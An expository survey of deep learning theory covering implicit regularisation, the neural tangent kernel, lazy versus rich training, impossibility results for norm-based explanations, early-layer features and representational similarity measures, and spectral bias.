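Joining neighbouring data points with straight lines, with suitable slopes at the two ends, gives the lowest possible penalty, but other curves can match it. If the slopes between four successive points are 0, 1 and 2, a curve whose slope rises gradually from 0 to 2 across the middle gap has no higher penalty than one with two abrupt kinks. Savarese and colleagues fitted ten points with networks of 20 and 100 hidden units and got two different functions, both with the lowest possible penalty of 4.35. An exact formula for the preference can therefore leave a network's predictions undetermined.

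*A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (Ongie, Soudry and colleagues, 2019) extends the formula to several inputs, where each unit creases the function along a line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent. It separates the contributions of these creases with the Radon transform, which adds up a function's values over every such plane. The function's norm measures how large the weights must be to represent it. With d inputs, this norm is roughly the total size of the (d+1)th derivative of the sums as the planes shift. For a bump of fixed height, the norm is inversely proportional to the radius. With two or more inputs, a piecewise linear function that is zero outside a limited region generally has infinite norm.

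Depth changes these costs. Ongie and colleagues found a function of two inputs that has a small cost for networks with two hidden layers but an infinite cost for networks with one. The formula for one hidden layer is therefore a poor guide to the bias of deeper networks.

Finding the fit with the smallest penalty means searching over infinitely many functions. In *Banach Space Representer Theorems for Neural Networks and Ridge Splines*, Parhi and Nowak (2020) proved that, under mild conditions, one of the best solutions is a finite network with no more hidden units than training examples. They also bounded the error on new data for functions with a small penalty. These theorems identify the best solutions to the penalised problem, but they do not show that gradient descent finds one, and training without the penalty need not keep its value small.

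### The neural tangent kernel

For infinitely wide networks, theorists can follow gradient descent from start to finish. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, studied fully connected networks of any depth. The kernel in the title measures how much a gradient step on one input changes the output for another:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

K usually changes during training because the gradients with respect to the weights change as the weights do. Jacot and colleagues proved that as the hidden layers become infinitely wide, K approaches a function that stays fixed throughout training. This function depends only on the depth, the type of unit and the scale of the starting weights. This fixed kernel describes how training changes what a wide network computes, starting from the Gaussian process in the earlier sections.

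Let f now stand for the list of outputs on the training examples, y for the list of correct outputs, and K for the table of kernel values between training examples. With squared error and very small steps,

df/dt = −K(f − y)

An eigenfunction of K is a pattern of outputs that K merely multiplies by a number, its eigenvalue λ. The part of the error that has this pattern shrinks as e^(−λt), independently of the rest.

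Suppose there are two training inputs, and K is 1 between each input and itself and 0.9 between the two. The first eigenfunction raises both outputs equally and has eigenvalue 1.9. The second raises one output and lowers the other, and has eigenvalue 0.1. An error common to both outputs halves every 0.36 units of time, but an error in the difference between them takes 6.9 units to halve. The network therefore takes 19 times as long to learn to tell these two similar inputs apart as it does to learn what they have in common.

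The network's output is now linear in the changes to its weights, so, as in linear regression, training finds the fit to the data with the smallest total change in the weights. This is kernel regression, a standard method that predicts the output for a new input from its kernel values with the training examples. Simon and colleagues report that the kernel and the structure of the inputs are enough to predict the test error accurately for arbitrary targets. They also cite evidence that fine-tuning a language model (training it further on a narrower task) comes close to this regime.

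*Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks* (2025) lists the assumptions behind the theory, including special scaling factors in the network and weights that hardly move from their starting values. The original proof also requires smooth units, which excludes ReLU, though Jacot and colleagues doubt this restriction is necessary. According to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), the main limitation is that a fixed kernel cannot capture how a network learns features. Simon and colleagues add that linearised models often appear to need far more examples than real networks.

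### Lazy and rich training

Training is lazy when the internal features barely move from their starting values and rich when they change substantially. A wide network can learn lazily because many tiny changes add up. Suppose the network adds the contributions of n hidden units and divides by √n. If every contribution changes by δ in the desired direction, the output changes by nδ/√n = δ√n. To change the output by 1, each contribution must change by only 1/√n, which is 0.01 for 10,000 units and approaches zero as n grows.

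If a network divides the sum of its n hidden units' contributions by n, changing every contribution by δ changes the output by δ. Changing the output by about 1 then requires each contribution to change by about 1, however many units there are. Infinitely wide networks can therefore learn features, and whether they do depends on how their output is scaled with width.

Networks of finite width behave similarly. Simon and colleagues reproduced an experiment by Chizat and colleagues in which a network with 200 hidden units was trained to imitate a network with three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its weights grew and their directions clustered around those of the three units. When they multiplied it by 30, the weights hardly moved, although the loss still fell. The scale of the initial weights has a comparable effect in diagonal linear networks, where a large scale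 leads to lazy training and favours solutions with a small Euclidean norm, while a small scale leads to rich training and sparse solutions.

### Where the calculations break down

In rich training the kernel changes over time, and the equation becomes df/dt = −K(t)(f − y). The kernel depends on the weights, and the weights change according to the remaining errors. The eigenfunctions therefore shift as the network learns, and the error no longer splits into parts that shrink independently.

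The layers also affect one another. In a two-layer linear network, how fast each layer learns depends on the weights in the other, and Saxe and colleagues found an exact solution only by choosing initial weights that keep the components separate. From other initial weights, the components compete for the hidden units. In a ReLU network, which units are active depends on the input and changes during training, so there is no fixed set of components to separate.

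Adding a layer also makes the loss non-convex. When a loss is convex, the midpoint between two perfect solutions is also perfect. For a component of strength 1 in the two-layer linear network, (a, b) = (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are both perfect, but their midpoint (0, 0) gives the component a strength of 0. Where training ends then depends on the path it takes. With very small steps, a² − b² stays constant during training, and its value determines where a run with one component ends. Simon and colleagues describe similar conserved quantities in nonlinear networks, but these only narrow down the endpoint, and the random batches of stochastic gradient descent disturb them.

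Many of these results also assume infinitely small steps. For a loss of ½hw², where h is the curvature, a step of size η multiplies w by 1 − ηh, so w diverges if h exceeds 2/η. Simon and colleagues describe experiments on CIFAR-10 in which the largest curvature of the loss rose to about 2/η and then stayed near that value. Larger steps therefore keep training in flatter regions. For gradient descent on the whole training set, theorists can approximate this effect by assuming very small steps and adding a penalty on curvature. They do not yet know how the penalty affects features, or why it sometimes improves generalisation.

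When several quantities go to infinity, the result can depend on which goes first. The fraction width/(width + examples) approaches 1 if width goes to infinity first and 0 if the number of examples does. Similarly, an infinitely wide network can fit any fixed training set perfectly, but a network of fixed width cannot fit unlimited noisy data. Engineers increase width and the number of examples together, so a realistic theory may have to keep their ratio fixed. In residual networks, the infinite-depth limit also depends on whether each layer's contribution is divided by the depth or by its square root. Simon and colleagues say it is not yet clear which of these limits matters more.

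Finally, the solvable models need inputs with a simple mathematical description. Saxe and colleagues assume uncorrelated inputs, and much of the work on nonlinear networks assumes Gaussian ones. Nobody has a comparable description of photographs. Simon and colleagues suggest trying to write down a function that distinguishes dogs from cats using only the pixels, and remark that the difficulty of doing so is the reason for deep learning. Exact results exist for some nonlinear networks that learn features, but each covers a special case, and no framework unites them.

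### What the impossibility results exclude

Norms were the obvious candidates for the quantity R that training minimises. Gunasekar and colleagues studied matrix factorisation, which is equivalent to training a linear network with several layers. They conjectured that gradient descent from small initial weights finds the solution with the lowest nuclear norm, which is the sum of the component strengths. Razin and Cohen (2020) proved in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* that no norm can describe the bias in general.

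Their counterexample is a two-by-two matrix. Its top-right and bottom-left entries are 1, its bottom-right entry is 0, and the top-left entry, x, is missing. The nuclear norm and other common norms are lowest when x = 0.

The determinant of such a matrix is the product of the two entries on the main diagonal minus the product of the other two. Razin and Cohen showed that training never changes its sign. With common random initializations, the determinant starts positive with probability one half. When it starts positive, x times the bottom-right entry always exceeds the product of the other two entries. That product approaches 1 while the bottom-right entry approaches 0, so x must grow without limit. By the time the bottom-right entry has fallen to 0.01, x is above about 100.

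Every norm of the matrix then goes to infinity, while the matrix gets closer to rank 1. The strengths of its two components are both 1 at x = 0, but they are 100.01 and 0.01 at x = 100.

The theorem excludes every norm and quasi-norm (a looser measure of size) as a general description of the bias in linear networks with two or more layers. It assumes infinitely small steps and starting weights that are balanced between neighbouring layers. Razin and Cohen's proof that the loss reaches zero covers only two-layer networks with one special kind of start, and they relied on experiments for the rest. The theorem does not exclude rank, which they consider a better candidate. In their experiments, a class of nonlinear networks also tended towards solutions of low rank, suitably defined.

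Vardi and Shamir excluded far more candidates, but for a different model, a single ReLU unit that computes max(0, w·x) and is trained on squared error from zero with infinitely small steps. They proved that if training ends at the solution with the lowest R(w) whenever it reaches a perfect fit, then with three or more inputs R must have the same value for all non-zero weights, so it doesn't rank any of them above the others.

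The proof starts from three training examples. The inputs are (3, −1, 0), (4, 2, 0) and (0, γ, γ), and the correct outputs are 16, 18 and 0. Any weights (5, −1, s) with s ≤ 0 fit all three, whatever the value of γ. Early in training, the third example pushes the third weight down until the unit's output for that example reaches zero. The final s is 0 when γ = 0, about −0.04 when γ = 1 and about −0.21 when γ = 5. Training therefore ends at different points in the same set of solutions, so R must be equal at all these points. Vardi and Shamir rotated and rescaled the examples to get more such equalities, then linked them to show that R is equal at every non-zero weight vector.

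The exact rule fails only slightly here, since the solution for γ = 5 is less than 0.1% longer than the shortest solution, (5, −1, 0). Vardi and Shamir also proved that for a single ReLU unit, the final weights are never more than twice as long as the shortest solution, w*. Training starts from zero, at distance ‖w*‖ from w*, and this distance never increases. The final weights therefore lie within ‖w*‖ of w*, so their length is at most 2‖w*‖. This approximate rule is enough for useful generalisation guarantees when w* is short.

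They obtained a similar result for a network with one hidden ReLU unit. Training keeps the weights in its two layers balanced, and R must again be constant among balanced weights. This result depends on an assumption about where training ends, which they supported with simulations but did not prove. Neither result excludes a rule that depends on the training data as well as the weights. Such rules must be restricted somehow, however, because one could always define R as 0 for the weights that training returns and 1 for all others.

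### The case for a general theory

Simon and colleagues (April 2026) take the solved cases as evidence for the general theory they expect. They call it learning mechanics, by analogy with physics, and expect it to predict averages, such as the test loss, rather than give worst-case guarantees. Besides solvable models and limits, their evidence includes simple empirical laws, progress in understanding settings such as the step size, and similarities between networks trained in different ways. They also describe a common belief that practical networks roughly approximate infinitely large ones. Nobody has proved this or stated it precisely, but they say that a general benefit of finite size would refute it if networks could not get that benefit in any other way.

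Some sceptics argue that decades of work by competent people would have found a theory if one existed. Simon and colleagues reply that the successes of deep learning are recent, that the field has grown, and that researchers can now test ideas quickly by experiment. Other sceptics object that solvable models are far too primitive to explain large language models. Simon and colleagues answer that partial theories are already useful. For example, engineers can choose a step size on a small network and transfer it to a much larger one. This is good evidence that theory can help, but predicting a good step size is much easier than predicting which function a network will learn.

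Other sceptics say that only a model's high-level behaviour matters, or that the field needs a theory of data instead of a theory of networks. Simon and colleagues agree that the field needs both the study of high-level behaviour and a theory of data, and they see their work as one of several levels of explanation. Some sceptics also expect AI systems to understand themselves before people understand them. Simon and colleagues think human experts will more likely remain involved in the main advances, and they argue that people who oversee AI will need a theory they can understand.

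The central question about inductive bias is whether deep networks minimise some precise measure of complexity among functions with low loss. Simon and colleagues list this as an open problem and suggest program length, circuit size and the norm of the weights as candidate measures. Vardi and Shamir's theorem rules out any such measure as an exact rule for a single ReLU unit. The unit computes a different function for each non-zero weight vector, so any measure of the function's complexity is also a function of the weights, which the theorem excludes. Simon and colleagues expect their theory to fail in many small, hand-built cases, so they could accept this exception. But a measure that covered such cases too would have to be approximate or depend on the training data.

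## What do early layers learn, and how alike are they across networks?

The early layers of image networks mostly learn to detect small local patterns, beginning with edges and colour contrasts. The early layers of language models join pieces of words. Networks that start from different random weights learn many of the same early features, often even when their training data differ. Simon and colleagues list such common representations among the regularities that a theory of deep learning should explain. The degree of similarity is harder to establish because it depends on what researchers compare and how they measure it.

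### Edges and colours

Researchers have studied early features most closely in convolutional networks. Each filter in a convolutional layer is a small grid of weights. The layer places the filter over every patch of the image in turn, multiplies each pixel by the weight at the same position and adds up the results.

Many first-layer filters look like Gabor filters, which are small striped patches that fade towards their borders. For vertical stripes, the weight at position (x, y), measured from the centre, is

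g(x, y) = e^(−(x² + y²)/2s²) cos(2πx/w + p)

The exponential makes the pattern fade over a distance of about s, the cosine produces stripes that repeat every w pixels, and p shifts the stripes sideways. With a shift of a quarter cycle, the weights on one side of the centre are the negatives of those on the other. The filter then outputs zero for a patch of uniform brightness and a large positive or negative value for a vertical edge through the centre. Rotating the pattern gives a detector for edges at another angle. Most of the other first-layer filters respond to contrasts between colours and look like coloured blobs.

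Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) report in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* that these filters appear with different image collections and training objectives, including some that use no labels. The filters are so common that researchers suspect badly chosen settings or a software bug if a network trained on photographs has anything else in its first layer.

### Curves, textures and boundaries

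Beyond the first layer, weights connect to other units instead of pixels, so we learn little from displaying them as images. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) combines three other ways of finding out what a unit detects.

Feature visualisation starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to increase a unit's response. Because each change is made to raise the response, the final image shows what causes the unit to respond. But *Feature Visualization* warns that this usually produces a single extreme example, although a unit may respond to several kinds of pattern. Researchers can reduce the problem by optimising several images at once and favouring differences between them. They also look at dataset examples, which are real images that make the unit respond. To draw tuning curves, a method from neuroscience, they generate artificial images that differ in one property, such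 as the angle of a line, and plot the response against that property.

In 2020 a collaboration called the Circuits project began to publish such studies of InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. The researchers sorted the 1,056 units in its first five layers into families:

| Layer | Typical features |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gabor-like edge filters, colour contrasts |
| 2 | Edges regardless of which side is darker, colour contrasts |
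| 3 | Lines, tiny curves and corners, simple textures |
| 4 | Curves, small circles, triangles, changes from fine to coarse texture |
| 5 | Object boundaries, spirals, fur, crude heads |

The researchers made these categories by hand and considered many of them a matter of convenience. They examined some families much more closely than others. *Curve Detectors* explains that they studied curves because curves seemed a modest step up from Gabor filters and artificial curves are easy to generate.

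The high-low frequency detectors were more surprising. Fifteen units in the fourth layer respond to fine detail on one side and coarse or blurred texture on the other, such as a hummingbird's feathers against an out-of-focus background. Each unit responds to a limited range of angles, and together they cover the full circle. To see how the network builds these detectors, the researchers examined the weights from the previous layer and found one group of units that responds to fine texture and another that responds to coarse texture. On one side, each detector receives positive weights from one group and negative weights from the other, and on the opposite side the signs are reversed. In the fifth layer, eight of the 20 units most strongly connected to these detectors help detect object boundaries.

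The researchers found similar detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, always between 29% and 33% of the way through the network. They also found some likely examples in an AlexNet trained to recognise places instead of objects. This is good evidence that one unexpected feature recurs, but we cannot infer from matching examples what share of a network's early features has counterparts in other networks.

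### Features spread over several units

Some units respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by using a different combination of units for each feature. In that case, researchers who look at units one at a time will miss some features.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, looked for such features with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder approximates the activity x of a group of units as

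x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here b is a constant, each dᵢ is a fixed direction (a particular combination of units), and fᵢ(x) is the strength of that feature for the current input. Training adjusts the directions so that the sum closely reproduces x, while a penalty keeps most strengths at zero. Gorton used between two and eight times as many directions as units and trained on five billion samples of activity.

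The Circuits researchers had found no curve detectors for certain orientations. The autoencoder recovered features that closely matched the known curve detectors, as well as new ones for several of the missing orientations. It also split up some of the confusing units. For example, one unit that responded to curves in two very different orientations separated mainly into three features, one for each curve and one for both. When Gorton increased the penalty, the feature for both curves weakened and the other two strengthened, which suggests that the combined feature was partly a product of the method.

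Gorton calls this a very early report and gives examples rather than a systematic count. The result still matters for comparing networks, because two networks can share a feature even if no single unit in one matches a single unit in the other.

### Joining word pieces

A language model reads text as tokens, which may be whole words or fragments. "Libertarian" can be split into "Liber" and "tarian", neither of which has the meaning of the whole word. Early layers combine such pieces, which researchers call detokenisation. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work that found units responding to compound words. Other researchers found that early layers build representations of names such as "Beats Music".

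Kamoda and colleagues examined the first attention layer of GPT-2 without running the model. An attention layer moves information between tokens. It consists of several heads, each of which scores the current token and those before it and takes a weighted mixture of information from them. In the first layer, the input for each token is the sum of a vector e for the token itself and a vector for its position. The score multiplies two such sums, so it expands into separate terms. One of them, apart from a scaling factor, is

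eᵢ W eⱼᵀ

where i is the current token, j is an earlier one and W contains the head's weights. The term depends only on which two tokens they are, so anyone can calculate it for every pair in the vocabulary. When the current token is "iens", the highest-scoring earlier token in two of the heads is "sap", which gives "sapiens". When it is "Jackson", one head gives the highest scores to "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael".

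In the best head, tokens that form a word or phrase with the current one outscore others about 88% of the time on average. In four of the twelve heads this happens less than half the time, so only some heads seem to specialise in it. The position terms favour nearby tokens, so together these weights direct attention to tokens that are both close and related.

Reading the weights cannot show whether the model depends on this attention. Busigin and Pinter (2026) tested this in *Inside the LLM Word Factory* by intervening in Llama 2 7B. They took English words that the model normally reads as one token and split them in two. They measured success by the cosine similarity between the representations of the split word and the whole word in the second-to-last layer. "Folder" split into "fo" and "lder" scored 0.94, while "food" split into "fo" and "od" scored 0.51. Among the fifth of splits with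 the highest scores, the model's most probable next token was the same as for the whole word 78% of the time, compared with 24% in the lowest fifth.

Their main tool was activation patching. They ran the model on two inputs, copied one component's activity from the first run into the second, and measured how much of the gap between the two results this closed. In one set of pairs, only the first piece differed, as in "po-or", which the model reconstructed well, and "err-or", which it did not. Copying the attention output in the model's second layer closed 53% of the gap, more than copying any other single component. In the other set, only the last piece differed, as in "fo-lder" and "fo-od". Copying the attention output closed just 1% of the gap in these pairs, while copying the output of the feedforward block that follows it closed 53%. Attention therefore brings information from the first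 piece to the last, and the feedforward block combines the information from both.

The attention effect was mostly limited to split words. On a measure suited to both cases, it closed 51% of the gap for split words but only 6% for ordinary pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat".

Busigin and Pinter found the same division of labour in twelve models from eight families, always within the first 6% to 30% of the layers. Models that encode position by rotating their internal vectors needed one to five layers, and models that learn a separate vector for each position needed five to ten. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier, on activity from the early layers alone. It ranked successful reconstructions above failed ones 94% of the time for isolated words and 97% for words in natural text. The patching experiments cover only English words that the model can also read as a single token, so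 names and rare words may work differently.

### Moving layers between networks

If early features are general, those learned on one task should also work in a network trained on another. Yosinski and colleagues tested this by randomly dividing the 1,000 classes of ImageNet into two halves, A and B, with about 645,000 pictures each. They trained an eight-layer network on each half. Then they copied the first n layers of the network trained on A into a new network, froze them, and trained the remaining layers on B from random weights. The baseline, an ordinary network trained on B, classified 62.5% of new pictures correctly.

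The first two layers transferred almost perfectly. Copying three layers reduced accuracy slightly, and copying four or more reduced it further. Part of this loss occurred even without a change of task. As a control, Yosinski and colleagues copied layers from the network trained on B, froze them and trained the rest on B again. Accuracy still fell when they kept between three and six layers, most of all with four or five. Units in neighbouring layers had adapted to one another during the original training, and the new upper layers could not recover that adaptation. This caused most of the loss with three to five copied layers. With six or seven, the main cause was that the features were specific to A.

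The random division made the two tasks similar, because each half contained several kinds of cat and many kinds of dog, so Yosinski and colleagues also separated 551 mostly man-made classes from 449 natural ones. With seven copied layers, accuracy fell by about 25 percentage points, compared with 8 for the random division. Features from the distant task still did better than random ones. When the first layers had random frozen weights, accuracy fell quickly with one or two such layers and was close to chance with three or more. Earlier experiments on smaller networks had found random filters almost as good as learned ones, and Yosinski and colleagues thought that better settings might improve their own result with random weights.

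Copied layers also helped when training could change them. Networks that started with layers from A and then trained fully on B scored 1.6 points higher on average than networks trained only on B. Networks that started with layers from B and trained for just as long did not improve in the same way, so longer training does not explain the gain.

Transfer measures whether one network's features are useful to another. They can be useful even if the two networks learn different features when each is trained on its own.

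### Scores for similar representations

To compare representations, researchers run two networks on the same n inputs and record the activity in a layer of each. Matching the units one by one rarely works, because they come in a different order and a feature may be spread over several of them. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) avoids this. In its linear form, it is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

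X has a row for each input and a column for each unit, with each unit's average subtracted, and Y is the corresponding matrix for the other network. ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score lies between 0 and 1, and rotating either layer's activity does not change it. It is high when pairs of inputs that produce similar activity in one layer also do so in the other.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that such scores can be high for unrelated networks. If two layers each have d units whose activity is independent random noise, their CKA score on n inputs is close to d/(n + d), although it should ideally be zero. With 1,024 inputs, the score is about 0.5 for layers of 1,024 units and 0.89 for layers of 8,192. Depth adds to the problem when researchers compare every layer of one network with every layer of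 the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers to compare and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so the deeper networks have more chances of a high score.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling. They randomly reordered the inputs for one network, which destroys any real correspondence, and calculated the score again. From many repetitions, they found a threshold τ that unrelated representations exceed only 5% of the time. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the corrected version of a score s is

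max( (s − τ)/(1 − τ), 0 )

A raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2 if the threshold τ is 0.5, but 0.59 if τ is 0.02. When researchers report the best match among many layers, they must set τ using the best match in each shuffled comparison.

The choice of measure still matters after this correction. Gröger and colleagues re-examined the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that networks converge on a common model of reality as they become more capable. They compared 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model on 1,024 captioned images. The correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. They also used a nearest-neighbour measure, which counts how many of each input's ten closest inputs are the same in both networks. Unrelated networks share only about 1% of these neighbours on average, however wide their layers are. This measure's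 correlation with ability stayed near 0.85 after correction.

Gröger and colleagues conclude that capable networks increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that the measures of neighbours and distances differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast is hard to interpret. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) reviews four studies that used different criteria and reached conflicting conclusions about the same models. This work searched whole networks for the best match, so it does not show how similar early layers are. However, a CKA score for early layers needs the same corrections.

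Comparisons with the brain are equally sensitive to such choices. Leutenegger (2026), in *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment*, reported that training makes networks less similar to V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and that standard training reduces the similarity more than two biologically inspired rules do. Leutenegger later withdrew the comparison between rules because a software fault had left some normalisation layers in the wrong mode. The remaining finding is also in doubt. *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (2026) tried 36 combinations of analysis choices on the same brain dataset, and whether trained or untrained networks matched V1 better depended on the combination.

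### Comparing the weights

Guth and Ménard (2024), in *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, compared networks' weights directly. A convolutional layer combines both neighbouring positions in the image and channels, the separate maps of activity that the previous layer's filters produce. Guth and Ménard analysed positions and channels separately, using VGG, a standard type of network.

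Each pair of an input channel and an output channel has its own grid of weights, so a layer with 64 input and 128 output channels has 8,192 grids. Guth and Ménard first treated each 7-by-7 grid as a list of 49 numbers and calculated the covariance of these lists, a 49-by-49 table that records how the weights at each pair of positions vary together. Each eigenvector of the table is a 7-by-7 pattern, and the patterns with the largest eigenvalues account for most of the variation. If a few patterns account for nearly all of it, every grid in the layer is roughly a weighted sum of those few.

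The leading patterns were nearly the same in every layer from the second onwards, although they became slightly wider with depth, and the first layer had a different set. The patterns were also recognisably similar between networks with 3-by-3 and 5-by-5 grids, and between networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Guth and Ménard built networks whose spatial filters were fixed copies of the first five patterns and their negatives. Training only the channel weights recovered most of the original performance.

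Channels are harder to compare because their order and meaning differ between networks. Suppose two units have swapped places, so an input that produces the activity (3, 1) in one network produces (1, 3) in another. A unit in the next layer of the first network with weights (2, 0) outputs 6. A unit in the second network needs the weights (0, 2) to compute the same function, so the two units would seem to do different things if we compared their weights directly.

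Guth and Ménard therefore aligned the layers first. If φ(x) and φ′(x) are the activities that input x produces in the two networks, they found the rotation or reflection A that minimises

average over x of ‖Aφ(x) − φ′(x)‖²

They applied A to the next layer's weights, calculated the covariance of the channel weights in each network, and compared the eigenvectors. They also reduced the eigenvalues to remove noise caused by the random starting weights and the limited number of units. Their similarity score is 0 for a randomly rotated copy of the same covariance and 1 for a fresh sample from it.

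Two networks trained on ImageNet from different random weights had very similar channel eigenvectors. Networks trained on different datasets, including two disjoint sets of 100 ImageNet classes, also had similar eigenvectors over several layers. The similarity decreased with depth, which fits the transfer experiments.

Guth and Ménard repeated both analyses on networks trained with random labels. The spatial patterns were the same apart from slight distortions, so they can form without meaningful labels. The channel weights were mostly different, with a similarity of about 0.2 between networks trained on true and random labels. But networks trained on two different sets of random labels had very similar channel weights up to about the fifth layer.

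These results come only from VGG-type networks. The channel comparisons also used small images and fixed spatial filters, so they do not show that ordinary networks would match as closely.

### Claims of universality

The master key filters hypothesis is a stronger claim about the spatial filters of depthwise-separable networks, in which each spatial filter works on a single channel and a separate step mixes the channels. Researchers grouped the filters of such networks, based on ConvNeXt, and reduced them to eight typical ones. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari, 2025) models these as differences between nearby values in a Gaussian-blurred image. A reduced ConvNeXt that used only eight idealised filters of this kind was almost as accurate on ImageNet as one that learned its filters from scratch.

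This shows that a network can work with very few spatial filters, but it may not need these particular eight. Guth and Ménard cite work by George Cazenavette and colleagues in which networks with random spatial filters performed about as well as usual, as long as they could learn how to mix the channels. The random layers that Yosinski and colleagues tested also had fixed channel weights, which may be why they performed so badly.

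In *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) looked for common structure in all the weights of more than 1,200 models. For each architecture, they compared corresponding layers across many models, subtracted the average weights and searched for the directions that explain most of the remaining variation. A small number of directions explained most of it in 500 vision transformers, 50 LLaMA models and 500 adapters (small sets of extra weights that adjust an existing model to a new task) for the language model Mistral 7B.

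Kaushik and colleagues propose that networks of the same architecture converge on the same few directions regardless of their task or starting weights. The adapters are weak evidence for this because they all modify the same model. Subtracting the average removes what the models have in common at the start, but the starting weights also determine the gradients. If the weights move only a little, as in lazy training, the changes in all the models are combinations of the same gradients, so some overlap would be likely even if networks with different starting weights had nothing in common. Kaushik and colleagues' analysis of networks trained from scratch, including a ResNet-50, is a better test.

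Their method cannot compare different architectures. They prove that, under certain assumptions, one can accurately estimate a common set of directions from enough models and data, but they say explicitly that this does not prove universality. The hypothesis covers all layers and does not single out early ones.

### Where Gabor-like filters fail to appear

Even networks trained on photographs do not always learn clean Gabor-like filters. Many of InceptionV1's first-layer filters are messy versions of the usual types. The Circuits researchers suspected that the training signal reached the first layer only weakly, since the network predates several techniques that make deep networks easier to train. Filter size also matters, because a 3-by-3 filter can detect an edge, but its nine weights can barely represent several stripes that fade towards the border.

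The learning rule can also affect the filters. Backpropagation, the usual way of calculating gradients, passes errors backwards through the same weights that carry activity forwards, which seems implausible in a brain. *Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation* (Kang, Richards and Sabatini, 2026) compared it with two rules that learn separate backward weights by adding random noise to the units' activity and observing the effects. One rule adds independent noise to every unit, while the other restricts the noise to the main directions in which the layer's activity normally varies.

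Kang and colleagues trained AlexNet on ImageNet with each rule, and all three versions learned broadly Gabor-like filters. The filters learned with independent noise also had a strong speckled pattern on top of the stripes. This version was the least accurate, so the speckle may reflect poorer training rather than a preference for other features. Both noise-based rules estimate the gradient that backpropagation calculates exactly, so the experiment doesn't show whether a rule that doesn't follow the gradient would also produce Gabor-like filters.

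## In what order do networks learn?

Networks usually learn coarse patterns before fine ones, and simple statistics of their data before complicated ones. Their early layers also tend to settle before the later ones. Each of these orders varies with the data as well as the network.

### Why the order matters

The order of learning is evidence about inductive bias because training often ends before the network has learned everything it could. Engineers commonly stop when the error on held-out data begins to rise, so the network keeps only what it has learned by then. The order can also determine which feature the network relies on when two features predict the labels equally well. Learning the first feature removes most of the error, which leaves little for the second to correct.

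Suppose the label y is +1 or −1, and a linear predictor receives two inputs, 3y and y. Let a and b be the shares of the correct output that come from the first and second input. With squared error, very small steps and suitable units of time,

da/dt = 9(1 − a − b) and db/dt = 1 − a − b

The first share, a, grows nine times as fast as the second, b, because its input is three times as large, which triples both the gradient and the effect of each change in the weight. If both shares start at zero, training ends at a = 0.9 and b = 0.1. If the two inputs later indicate different labels, the predictor outputs the label indicated by the first.

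We can't infer which features a network will end up using from the order in which it learns them if the features are distinguishable in the data and training lasts long enough. If the first input had the wrong sign in 10% of the examples, the predictor would still rely on it early on. But the squared error would have a single minimum at a = 0 and b = 1, so the predictor would end up using only the second input. Two-layer linear networks likewise learn strong components first but eventually learn them all. The order may also reflect the data more than the network. Dividing the first input by nine would make the second one faster to learn, without changing the predictor or the training rule.

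### Low frequencies first

A function has a high frequency if its output rises and falls many times over a short distance. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a ReLU network to reproduce the sum of ten sine waves, with 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50 cycles between 0 and 1. The network had six layers of 256 units, and they trained it for 80,000 steps, using 200 evenly spaced points at each step. Every 100 steps, they measured how much of each wave the network had reproduced, then averaged the results over ten runs.

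The network learned the waves in order of frequency, lowest first, even when the 50-cycle wave was ten times as tall as the 5-cycle wave. Squared error grows with the square of a wave's height, so the 50-cycle wave then accounted for 100 times as much of the loss as the 5-cycle wave. The network therefore did not simply start with the wave that would reduce the loss most.

Rahaman and colleagues give two reasons for this order, which they call spectral bias. First, a ReLU network's output consists of straight pieces. To follow a high-frequency wave, those pieces must be steep, which requires large weights, and training builds these up only gradually. Second, they calculated that in a network with one input, training can correct an error of high frequency k at a rate at most proportional to 1/k. With more inputs, this limit falls even faster in most directions. They also added random noise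 to the weights of a trained network, and this disrupted the high-frequency waves much more than the low-frequency ones. This suggests that the weights that produce high frequencies fill little of the weight space, which is consistent with the smooth functions that other researchers found in random ReLU networks.

Their experiments on MNIST show how the order of learning can affect generalisation. They took images from two classes, added a wave to the correct labels as noise, and tested the network against the original labels. Low-frequency noise did lasting damage to the network's test performance. With high-frequency noise, the test loss fell early in training, while the network was learning the original labels, and rose again as it began to fit the noise. Stopping training when the test loss was lowest would have given a network almost as good as one trained without noise.

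Spectral bias weakens when the inputs lie on a complicated curve. Rahaman and colleagues placed their data on a flower-shaped curve in the plane, whose distance from the centre at position z is

R(z) = 1 + ½ sin(2πLz)

where L is the number of petals. The more petals the curve had, the more easily the network learned high frequencies along it. For example, take the target sin(2π × 20z), which completes 20 cycles on the way round. On a circle, the network has to produce all 20 cycles. On a flower with 20 petals, the same target equals 2(R − 1), so it depends only on the distance from the centre and varies slowly across the plane.

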